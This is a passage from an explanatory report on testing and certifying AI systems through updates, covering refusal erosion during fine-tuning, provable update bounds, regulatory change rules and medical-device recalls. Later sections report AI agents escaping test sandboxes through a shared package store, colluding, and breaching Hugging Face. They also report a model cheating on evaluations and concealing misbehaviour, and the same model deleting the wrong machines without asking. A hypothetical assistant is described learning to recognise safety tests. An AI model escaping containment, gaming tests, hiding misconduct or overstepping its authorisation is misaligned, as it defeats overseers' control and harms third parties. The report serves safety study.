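In their main experiment, Bach and colleagues trained three models on four datasets in turn: Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They compared standard fine-tuning with their own method, which keeps only the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median and also leaves out examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low. They ran each version three times.

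The table shows the model's ability on the last three tasks and the share of AdvBench requests it answered harmfully. Task scores and harmful answers are averages over the stages of training, and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model and training | Task score | Backward transfer | Forgetting | Worst single drop | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 59.1% | −1.7 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 36.7% |
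| Qwen2.5-7B, selected examples | 60.9% | −1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 46.5% | +0.2 | −0.2 | 8.4 | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, selected examples | 46.4% | −1.7 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 54.2% | −18.5 | 18.5 | 32.5 | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, selected examples | 58.1% | −4.3 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 6.0% |

Loss of ability was a poor predictor of loss of safety. Under standard training, Llama lost no ability on average but answered 44.2% of the harmful requests. Qwen3 lost the most ability, including 32.5 points in mathematics after the medical training, yet gave the fewest harmful answers. A certifier who required backward transfer of at least 0 would have passed the Llama given standard training and rejected the one trained on selected examples, which gave fewer than half as many harmful answers. The forgetting metrics did not reveal the problem because they covered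 no safety task, whereas the hospital's score matrix did cover one.

Methods that protect skills don't necessarily protect refusals. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard defence against forgetting, discourages changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Llama trained with it still answered 40.2% of the AdvBench requests harmfully. On HarmBench, which adds jailbreaks and other attacks, the rate was 27.8% after standard training, 31.0% with elastic weight consolidation and 5.0% with selected examples. O-LoRA, which keeps what the model learns for each task in a separate part of its weights, lowered the HarmBench rate to 10.0%.

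Choosing examples at random also reduced harmful answers, to 31.1% for Qwen2.5 and 31.9% for Llama, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. The full method increased computation by 51%, and the models still gave harmful answers much more often than before fine-tuning. If a scheme allowed harmful answers to at most 5% of these requests, Qwen2.5 and Llama would have passed before fine-tuning and failed on average afterwards, even with selected examples.

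The models are small, and another language model judged their answers. The rates also varied widely between stages, so a certifier would need the rate for the version on sale rather than the average. Bach and colleagues deliberately left safety examples out of the later training, so their results don't show how well a vendor could protect refusals by including such examples at every stage.

Retesting a model after each update may give little warning that it is about to fail. Peng and colleagues, whose work Bach and colleagues build on, made random changes of increasing size to models' weights. Ability declined gradually, but refusals stayed almost intact until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. Removing a model's default system prompt could make refusals collapse after much smaller changes. An assistant might therefore pass its refusal test after five updates and fail it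 badly after the sixth.

### Systems that learn while people use them

Bach and colleagues trained their models in separate stages, so a certifier could retest after each one. A system that updated its weights during use would have no natural point for retesting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of such a system describes a snapshot, which soon stops matching the system people are using.

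Its analysis describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The assistant gets better at exploiting software faults by talking to security researchers. Many users who object to a refusal have good reasons, so it learns that giving way satisfies people. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and respond to them more cautiously.

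None of this requires an attacker. On the wards, a nurse who objects to a refusal is probably right most of the time, so an assistant that learned from those conversations might refuse less often, even in the rare cases when the nurse is wrong.

According to the analysis, continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the system could learn from the tests how to pass them. A laboratory could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, as the researchers in DARPA's programme did, but the result would apply only to that copy.

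The analysis suggests re-evaluating a system automatically once it drifts past a set limit from its tested state. Developers could also log what the system learns, keep the parts that produce safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn, or check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. None of these methods is ready for use, and current tools for examining a model's internals rely on the model staying fixed.

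This argument uses an invented example rather than an experiment. It also comes with the caveat that continual learning at scale hasn't reached the most capable models and may be some way off. Bach and colleagues' results support one of its premises, that harmless material can weaken refusals, but they come from fixed datasets and don't show how quickly a system would drift in live use.

### Keeping updates inside a proven region

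Some researchers try to guarantee that a model will keep a stated property after an update, before anyone knows what the update will be. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each weight. The model keeps the property as long as every weight stays within its range.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and flags a particular dose as dangerous when its output, 2w₁ + w₂, is above 0. Before further training, the output is 1. If each weight can move by up to 0.3, the lowest possible output is 2 × 0.7 − 1.3 = 0.1, so the model will still flag the dose after any training that keeps the weights within those ranges. If each weight can move by up to 0.4, the output could fall to −0.2, so the model is no longer guaranteed to flag the dose.

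For a real network, the method works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a property, such as at least 90% accuracy on the old task.
2. A program gives every weight a range and calculates a lower limit on the accuracy that any combination of weights within those ranges could produce.
3. It widens the ranges as far as it can while that limit still meets the requirement.
4. During later training, any weight that leaves its range goes back to the nearest edge.

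The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, so in principle a vendor could update its model without retesting the old task.

The calculation in step 2 covers a finite set of test questions. To extend the guarantee to other questions from the same source, the researchers add a safety margin. With N questions and an accepted chance β that the guarantee is wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

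*Margin = √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)*

With 10,000 questions, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points. The hospital's limit on dosing errors is 1%, so the laboratory would need more than about 15,000 questions just to bring the margin below that limit.

In all the experiments, the property was accuracy on an earlier task. One network was a small digit recogniser with two convolutional layers and one further layer. With ResNet18, a larger image classifier, the researchers allowed later training to change only the final layer. For hate speech and sentiment analysis, they trained a single layer on top of frozen text representations from commercial models. None of these results guarantees anything about the text a language model writes.

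The method is hard to apply to larger models because the calculated limits become looser as a network gets deeper. The early layers can then have almost no room to change. Tight ranges also make it harder for the network to learn anything new. In one test with digits, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Using sample data from that task in advance to choose which weights could change raised accuracy to 73%.

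Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, preserve properties closer to safety than average accuracy is. One requires that an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons never advise "no conflict" for any input within stated limits. Others require an image classifier to give the same answer for nearly identical images, or a classifier of personal data to ignore a feature such as sex.

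The method attaches a certificate to each property, with limits on every neuron's output that an outside party can check layer by layer. Retraining discourages changes that would break these limits and corrects the weights if a limit is broken anyway. The method kept all the verified properties on models for four datasets, while ordinary continual learning often lost some. But someone must first write each property as a precise condition on inputs and outputs, which is possible for a collision warning but much harder for a rule such as "never mislead a tired doctor".

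Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, apply the idea of a proven region to agents that learn by trial and error. They tested their method in two simple simulated games, crossing a frozen lake and landing a spacecraft, and report that it was the only one compared that preserved the original behaviour both provably and in practice.

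### Accepting a change only after a statistical test

Where proof is impractical, a developer can demand statistical evidence for each change. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, describe a gate that compares the current version of a system with a proposed one. It trains both from the same set of random starting points and records the difference in score for each pair. The proposal replaces the current version only if the evidence of a real improvement is strong enough. In the simplest form of the test, with n pairs and differences between a and b:

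*Lower limit = average gain − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)*

The gate accepts the change if the lower limit is above 0. Here δ is the chance of wrongly accepting a change that makes the score worse.

The chance of a lucky pass grows with each round, as it does with repeated attempts at a certificate, so the researchers set one error budget of 10% for the whole series. One way to divide it over ten rounds gives 3.4% to the first, 1.7% to the second and 0.34% to the tenth, so later proposals need stronger evidence. A variant uses the budget only on proposals that look promising in a quick preliminary test.

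The gate rejected at least one proposal whose preliminary result was misleading. On an image-recognition task with 100 categories, the proposal seemed to raise accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in a preliminary test with four pairs, but it lowered accuracy by 4 points in a longer test with 12 pairs. On another image task, the gate accepted one of ten proposals, and that one raised accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6% over 30 pairs. The remaining tests used small reinforcement-learning and optimisation tasks.

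In these experiments, a "harmful" change is one that lowers the average score, which was accuracy or reward. If a vendor scored only triage accuracy, a change that improved triage but removed half the refusals could pass the gate.

The guarantee also depends on a correct limit for how much two scores can differ. In the spacecraft-landing game, the researchers set this limit at 600 points. The accepted change gained 513 points on average, with a standard deviation of 307, so some differences probably exceeded the limit unless the researchers capped them.

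*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) stops a cycle of self-improvement when a measure of drift crosses a threshold set from 18 trial tasks. This can serve as a warning, but it proves nothing about the next change.

### Can a classifier guard endless self-modification?

A vendor might prefer a faster way to screen proposed changes, such as a program that labels each one safe or unsafe. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that such a classifier cannot keep the total risk bounded while a system improves itself indefinitely.

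For step n, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of all the δₙ to stay finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all the TPRₙ to grow without limit, so that improvement never stops. If safe and unsafe changes look partly alike to the classifier, a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes:

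*TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, with β below 1*

C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap. Suppose β is 0.75 and the gate becomes stricter over time, so that δₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/n². TPRₙ must then shrink at least as fast as 1/n^1.5. The sum of the TPRₙ values is therefore also finite, so the system accepts only a limited number of improvements.

Scrivens also calculates a limit for a finite series. The calculation assumes that the classifier's readings for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Over a million steps, with the δₙ adding up to 1, the TPRₙ of the best possible classifier add up to about 87. A gate that accepted half of all safe changes and no unsafe ones would have a total of 500,000. But the limit is very sensitive to the quality of the classifier. With the centres four standard deviations apart, the same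 formula gives about 226,000.

The result for endless series also requires the risk per step to fall at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens concedes that a classifier might meet both requirements if the risk fell more slowly. The basic version also assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe changes stays the same. The theory may not cover models with rounded weights. A classifier may also be good enough for a series of up to about a hundred changes, but a vendor that updates its assistant every month would make 120 in ten years.

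Scrivens's alternative is a gate that measures the distance between the old and new weights. If the current version has a safety margin m, and its behaviour changes by at most L for each unit of distance, any change smaller than m ÷ L is safe. This safe region resembles the proven regions described above but is simpler. The theorem does not apply to this gate because it assumes that every region a gate could accept contains some unsafe changes, and this region contains none. Nor would the theorem apply to a classifier that learned to accept the same region. Whether anyone can prove that a region is safe therefore matters more than whether the gate is called a classifier or a verifier.

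Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tests 18 classifiers on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 failed. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and only 42% of safe ones, while another ended up rejecting everything. The distance gate accepted all 500 changes it was tested on, and none of them were unsafe. But those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones used to test the classifiers. A typical change of the original size would have been about 21 times too large for the distance gate to accept.

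The largest network with a proven value for L had 17,408 weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, Scrivens had to estimate L and added a safety factor of five. The gate accepted 79% of the fine-tuning steps. The safety check found no violations among them, but a stricter check with 50 prompts found 20 violations that the simpler one had missed. Scrivens presents this as a test of the distance method, not of whether the definition of safety was adequate.

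Both papers are preprints by a single author, Scrivens, who acknowledges that the basic inequality is standard. The main doubt is therefore how well the assumptions describe real systems. The papers give reason to be careful with a gate used to screen thousands of changes, but they don't show that retesting an assistant after each of a few updates is futile.

### When a change requires a new approval

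Regulators need a rule for deciding which changes end an approval, because otherwise the vendor could sell a different assistant under the old certificate. The rule has to allow some changes, or a hospital could wait months for a corrected drug name.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

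Suppose the hospital's assistant falls under these rules. The vendor states in its documentation that the assistant will learn from new entries in the drug guide, keep dosing errors below 1% and refuse at least 97% of requests for unsafe advice. Learning that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. If the refusal rate drops to 83%, the change is outside those limits and may well be a substantial modification. But the vendor will discover the drop only if it tests refusals after the update, even if the update was meant to improve something else.

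The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to market the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

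Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the FDA's guidelines permit planned updates only if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe, and they present their proven regions as one way to show this. However, the guidance does not require a mathematical proof. A manufacturer can instead propose tests with acceptance criteria and run them on each new version before release.

In effect, the FDA then approves a battery and its thresholds in advance, and the manufacturer applies them to later versions. A plan for the hospital's assistant should therefore require the refusal tests after every change to the weights, even one that only teaches the assistant billing codes. It should also set one error budget for all updates combined.

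## Evidence from deployed systems

Even an assistant that nobody retrains can get worse as the ward around it changes. Measuring this effect means keeping a system unchanged and retesting it under each new condition, which is easier with a small research system than with a commercial chatbot. A detailed recent example comes from two old mines in Germany.

### New phones, new people and 34 months underground

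*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary smartphone can be used to locate its owner underground, where satellite navigation fails. Ore veins and other features of a mine slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field. The phone records these distortions as its owner walks, and a neural network matches up to 14 seconds of readings to a location. At the first site, a historic silver mine, there were 95 possible locations, most of them defined by a stretch of about 25 metres and a walking direction. The task is hard because the distortions are about as small as the sensor's errors.

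This was a research trial, and Platte and colleagues mention no certificate. It is therefore evidence about testing, not about certification.

They scored the network by its precision. For each location, they calculated how often the network was right when it named that location, then averaged over all locations. Random guessing among 95 locations scores about 0.01. The tests became harder in four stages:

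| Stage | What differs from the training data | Silver mine, median of 112 combinations of settings | Uranium mine, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| New device | The phone | 0.797 | 0.826 |
| New person | The phone and the person carrying it | 0.532 | 0.611 |
| Later date | The phone, the person and 34 months | 0.34 | Not tested |

By the last stage, only 42 of the 95 locations were still accessible, so the score of 0.34 covers fewer locations than the scores above it. In the uranium mine, each person always carried the same phones, so a "new device" there may also have meant a new person.

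A laboratory that ran only the first test, the usual one in this field, would have reported a score of 99%. Much of that score came from leakage. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping windows, and in some versions neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their readings, so a random split puts a near-copy of most test windows into the training data.

The random split was also a poor guide for a vendor choosing between versions. When the researchers left out a group of versions that failed at every stage, a version's rank in the random split had no clear relation to its rank with a new phone or a new person. Adding data about the phone's tilt and direction raised one type of model's score by 0.167 in the random split but lowered it by 0.087 with a new phone.

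Over 34 months, the median score for the most durable type of model fell from 0.656 to 0.187 when the researchers counted all 95 locations. Half of that 47-point drop arose only because 53 locations had closed, so nobody visited them and the network could not score there. The other 23 points are an upper limit on the effect of real change in the magnetic patterns, because the markers had been removed after the first campaign and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions. Some apparent errors are probably due to the resulting shifts in boundaries.

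Leaving the closed locations out of the score creates a different problem. For two types of model, more than 40% of answers were places that were no longer accessible, but these answers did not lower their precision on the remaining places. One of the two scored close to models that gave fewer such answers. A hospital could make the same mistake by checking only the assistant's answers about drugs in the current guide, which would leave out every answer that recommended a withdrawn drug. Platte and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on such answers.

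They also found that retraining the same network on identical data could give very different results. Of 77 trained copies of one version, 34 collapsed during training and each named a single location every time. The average score over all 77 copies was still about 30 times that of random guessing, so the version easily passed a statistical test of its average.

Their own rule is based on the weak copies instead. The score that 95% of copies exceed must be several times the score of random guessing. By the clean-trial formula, establishing with 95% confidence that at least 95% of copies exceed a given score takes at least 59 copies, or about 22 hours on a graphics processor for this network.

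After 34 months, the chosen version scored 0.392, which passed even the stricter form of the rule, a threshold of 0.238, or ten times random guessing. But its answers were still wrong more often than right. Passing this threshold shows that the network has learned something useful, but not that a rescue team can rely on it. Platte and colleagues let whoever deploys the system choose the multiple. Their later data come from only two walks by one person, so another surveyor might have got a noticeably different score.

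### Medical AI after approval

Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, sold a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. There was a similar gap between Epic's figures for the model and its results on the wards. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

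Given one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's sepsis model gave the patient with sepsis a higher risk 63% of the time. Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. The FDA had not cleared the model, so the case isn't evidence about the FDA's standards, but it shows why a hospital should check a vendor's risk score on its own patients. The data are from 2018 and 2019, and the figures don't describe later versions of the model.

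Cleared AI medical devices are closer to certified systems because an outside body has agreed that they may be sold. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route doesn't require prospective testing, in which patients are followed from the start of a trial. A device can also be cleared as equivalent to an older one that had little clinical testing itself. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how such gaps pass from one device to the next. By its count, 3 of the 1,357 cleared devices have been tested for their effect on patients' health.

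*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-cleared devices, or 4.8%. Half of those recalls came within 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study of clinical performance. Four of those 13 came with details of the study's design, and two gave results by age group.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Testing on real patients may catch faults before sale, but manufacturers that publish no clinical study may also be less careful in other ways. The analysis can't separate these two explanations.

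Recalls are a crude measure of whether the AI works. A manufacturer may recall a device for a physical hazard or a change made after sale, even if the AI was accurate throughout. A device that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because its errors look like ordinary missed diagnoses. The recently cleared devices among the 903 had also had little time to fail. So the 4.8% recall rate doesn't mean that the other 95.2% are safe, and FDA clearance does not rest on a fixed battery like the one the pharmacist is considering. The figures do show that officially approved devices can later be recalled, often within a year or two.

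### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, and an internal research model that it never meant to release. There is no sign that either model had been certified, but the breach is still useful evidence because OpenAI and an outside evaluator had both published test results for GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before it.

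METR (2026), an outside research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. If a certification scheme had set its threshold between the two, the model's result would have depended entirely on how the evaluator scored cheating.

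METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, not on whether the model respects limits. It noted that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour inside the company. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports the company's own tests, some of which answer a common criticism of fixed batteries. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted how many of the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast, for example, about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies. When OpenAI tried the method on the previous model, whose real rates it knew, its forecasts for prohibited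 content were off by a median factor of 1.2.

OpenAI did the same with its employees' coding agents, using another model to simulate the computer systems the agents worked on. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its instructions more often than the previous model, although OpenAI says the rates remained low. In one internal case, an employee allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

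In cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Two days after the system card came out, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The company was running ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in software to retrieve a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But all the sandboxes could reach a shared store of software packages. Agents used the store to exchange messages and found a way through it to the internet. They then used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

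According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

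The internal research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated an attack that the research model's agents had worked out, and copied some private data to a public page. One agent's attempts to gain wider access failed. The breach therefore doesn't directly contradict the system card, which described what GPT-5.6 Sol could do without help. But METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved what hundreds of agents did while sharing discoveries.

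### What the earlier tests had left out

The agents had behaved this way before the breach. OpenAI traces the first notes in the package store to May, during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, and staff decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as a record of warnings the company missed or did not act on.

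OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI also had no test of how readily a model would attack the computers around it during ExploitGym, and wrote one only after the breach. ExploitGym itself was faulty too. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Impossible items in a battery can wrongly fail a chatbot, and they can also give persistent agents a reason to look for a way around the rules.

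OpenAI did not monitor these evaluations with the programs that had reassured METR in June, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it by checking old records when it already knew what had gone wrong.

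One result favours certifying the finished product instead of the bare model. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it ran its new test with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack other computers could fall by a factor of more than 100. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. If it holds up, the breach is weak evidence of how often a hospital's assistant would do such a thing with all its safeguards on, and rather better evidence of what could happen if the vendor removed a safeguard after the assessment.

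### A release that testing stopped

Two months later, in September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Certification played no known part in the decision.

The case suggests that testing is still useful despite the breach. One serious failure in a realistic test is reason enough to wait, even if the tests leave out many situations.

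The quality of the decision is harder to judge. The public doesn't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether the faults would have appeared in the finished product. Because OpenAI shelved the model, there are no failures in public use to count, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was correct or excessively cautious. No certifier obliged OpenAI to shelve its own product, and another developer with the same results might have released it.

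### Why incident records are hard to interpret

People report failures selectively. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own agents, and a victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing. Developers that investigate thoroughly also record more incidents than those that don't look. METR admits that it knew while writing its report that harsh treatment could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions, but OpenAI could remove confidential information and set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

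The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for future cases, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training records to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. Without such access, the public can't tell whether the one case it sees was the only one or the first that somebody noticed.

The number of uses is usually missing too. The recall figures count devices, and a recalled device may have been used on ten patients or a million. Suppose hospitals with certified assistants report 20 wrong doses in a year from 100,000 questions, and hospitals with uncertified ones report 30 from 300,000. The certified assistants have twice the error rate, but they would look safer if only the error counts were reported.

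Even when the total number of agents is roughly known, the attack rate depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 700 attackers were a few percent at most. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The lower rate would reassure a buyer whose agents work alone, but the higher one matters if the agents can exchange messages.

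None of these records includes a comparison group of similar systems without a certificate. All 903 devices in the recall study had the FDA's permission, so the study can't show how many more faults there would have been without it. Comparing certified and uncertified assistants in ordinary use wouldn't isolate the effect of certification either, because careful vendors are more likely to apply for a certificate and well-run hospitals may be more likely to demand one. Those hospitals may also have fewer accidents for other reasons, or report more of the accidents they have.

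## Building a safety argument from test results

A battery score can support a claim about safety on a hospital ward only if someone spells out each step from the score to the claim and gives evidence for it. Engineers do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

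### The parts of a safety case

A safety argument starts with a top claim, such as "The assistant is safe enough for nurses on Ward 6 to use for dosing questions." *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns developers of the most capable models, uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The hospital therefore has to decide how much risk it would accept before anyone can argue about whether the assistant is safe enough.

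The author then breaks the top claim into sub-claims that together would make it true, for example that wrong answers are rare and that nurses catch most of them. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as a test result, a trial or a log. The author also lists the assumptions the argument relies on without proof, for example that the patients' weights in the records are correct.

A defeater is a finding that would undermine a sub-claim even if the evidence for that sub-claim was genuine. Suppose nurses caught nine in ten planted errors in a trial on a quiet afternoon. Finding that they caught only five in ten on a night shift would defeat the sub-claim that they catch most errors. Listing possible defeaters in advance makes it harder for the vendor to explain them away later.

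### The claim that the pass supports

The assistant in the score matrix passed its limits on average forgetting and forward transfer while complying with 17% of requests for unsafe dosage advice. A claim that lists each task with its own failure rate would have exposed this at once. Suppose the vendor repairs the fault and submits version 3.1. (The figures for the hospital are again invented.)

No earlier task now scores lower than it did after its own training, so the assistant passes on forgetting. It also passes on forward transfer, with an average of 0.15. The laboratory sends it 1,000 requests for unsafe dosage advice, and it refuses 990. To test consistency, the laboratory asks 1,000 dosing questions eight times each, and the assistant gets all eight answers right for 993 of them. These results support the following claim:

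> Version 3.1, with the instructions, drug guide and record access it had on 1 September, complies with at most 1.7% of requests for unsafe dosage advice. It gives at least one wrong answer in eight tries on at most 1.3% of dosing questions. Each limit has 95% confidence and applies to single typed questions about adult patients, drawn from the laboratory's question source.

The chance that at least one of the limits is wrong is at most 10%, so the confidence in both is at least 90%. Even if the laboratory had found no wrong answers, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would have been 0.3%.

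The forgetting result adds little, because the refusal score already shows how the assistant behaves after its billing training. The claim leaves out the transfer result, which is irrelevant to patients' safety. The claim also doesn't cover children, discharge letters, long conversations or version 3.2.

### From the laboratory to Ward 6

Suppose the hospital compares the assistant with current practice and decides to accept an average of at most one injury a year from the assistant's dosing answers on Ward 6. Staff on the ward ask it 100 dosing questions a day.

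| Quantity | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing questions a year | 36,500 | Ward logs |
| Wrong answers | At most 1.3%, or 475 | The battery |
| Wrong answers that would injure a patient if followed | 1 in 50, leaving 9.5 | Hazard analysis |
| Dangerous answers that nurses miss | 1 in 10, leaving 0.95 | Trial of human checks |

The assistant barely meets the hospital's limit, but only one of the four figures comes from the battery. If nurses caught half of the dangerous answers instead of nine in ten, the expected number of injuries on the ward would rise to nearly five a year, even though the test score stayed the same.

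In a hazard analysis, nurses, doctors and pharmacists start with an injury and work backwards through everything that could lead to it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses a "bow tie" diagram for this, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle, accidents on the right and barriers along the paths between them. On Ward 6, the hazard is a wrong dose on a nurse's screen. The cause might be an outdated drug guide or a weight recorded in pounds. One barrier is a program that blocks doses outside the normal range, and another is the nurse's check.

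The analysis also has to justify the figure of one in 50. Version 3.1 got only seven dosing questions wrong, which is far too few to support that figure. Pharmacists could instead grade several hundred wrong answers from older versions, but the safety case would then have to list the assumption that version 3.1 makes similar mistakes.

The laboratory tested questions about adults, so the software should refuse to give doses for anyone under 18. It should also turn off discharge letters and ordering until someone has tested them. A test in which staff try to get around these limits would show whether they work.

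**Human checks.** People often accept incorrect AI recommendations, and explanations do not reliably solve the problem, according to research cited in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026). The paper suggests matching the check to the risk of an action. Low-risk actions can be automatic, medium-risk actions need a person to see the evidence and confirm them, and high-risk actions need independent verification. For example, a nurse might confirm an ordinary antibiotic dose against the page of the drug guide, while a pharmacist calculates a chemotherapy dose without seeing the assistant's answer.

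Nurses may also check less carefully after months of correct answers, because they see serious errors too rarely to stay alert. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Their article is a perspective piece with no new data, but it gives the hospital a good reason to repeat the trial with planted errors after a year. The hospital should run the trial in a training room, where a missed error can't harm a patient.

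**Incident response.** Someone on every shift needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and staff need a way to work without it, such as the printed drug guide. A drill would show how long the changeover takes. The hospital also needs a named person to receive reports and a deadline for the vendor's reply.

All this evidence describes the ward at the time of the assessment. To keep relying on that evidence, the hospital has to monitor the assistant in use.

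### Indicators that keep the argument current

Denney and Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center connect measurements from daily operation to particular claims and barriers in a safety case. Their basic tool is the safety indicator, which consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, meaning the period or number of uses over which the operator calculates the metric.

Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to help steer itself along the ground. One barrier disengages the network when it can no longer judge the aircraft's position properly. The barrier failed in eight of 32 flight tests, so they estimate its reliability at 75%. They use this estimate and its uncertainty to derive an indicator that allows at most two failures in ten taxi runs under the same conditions.

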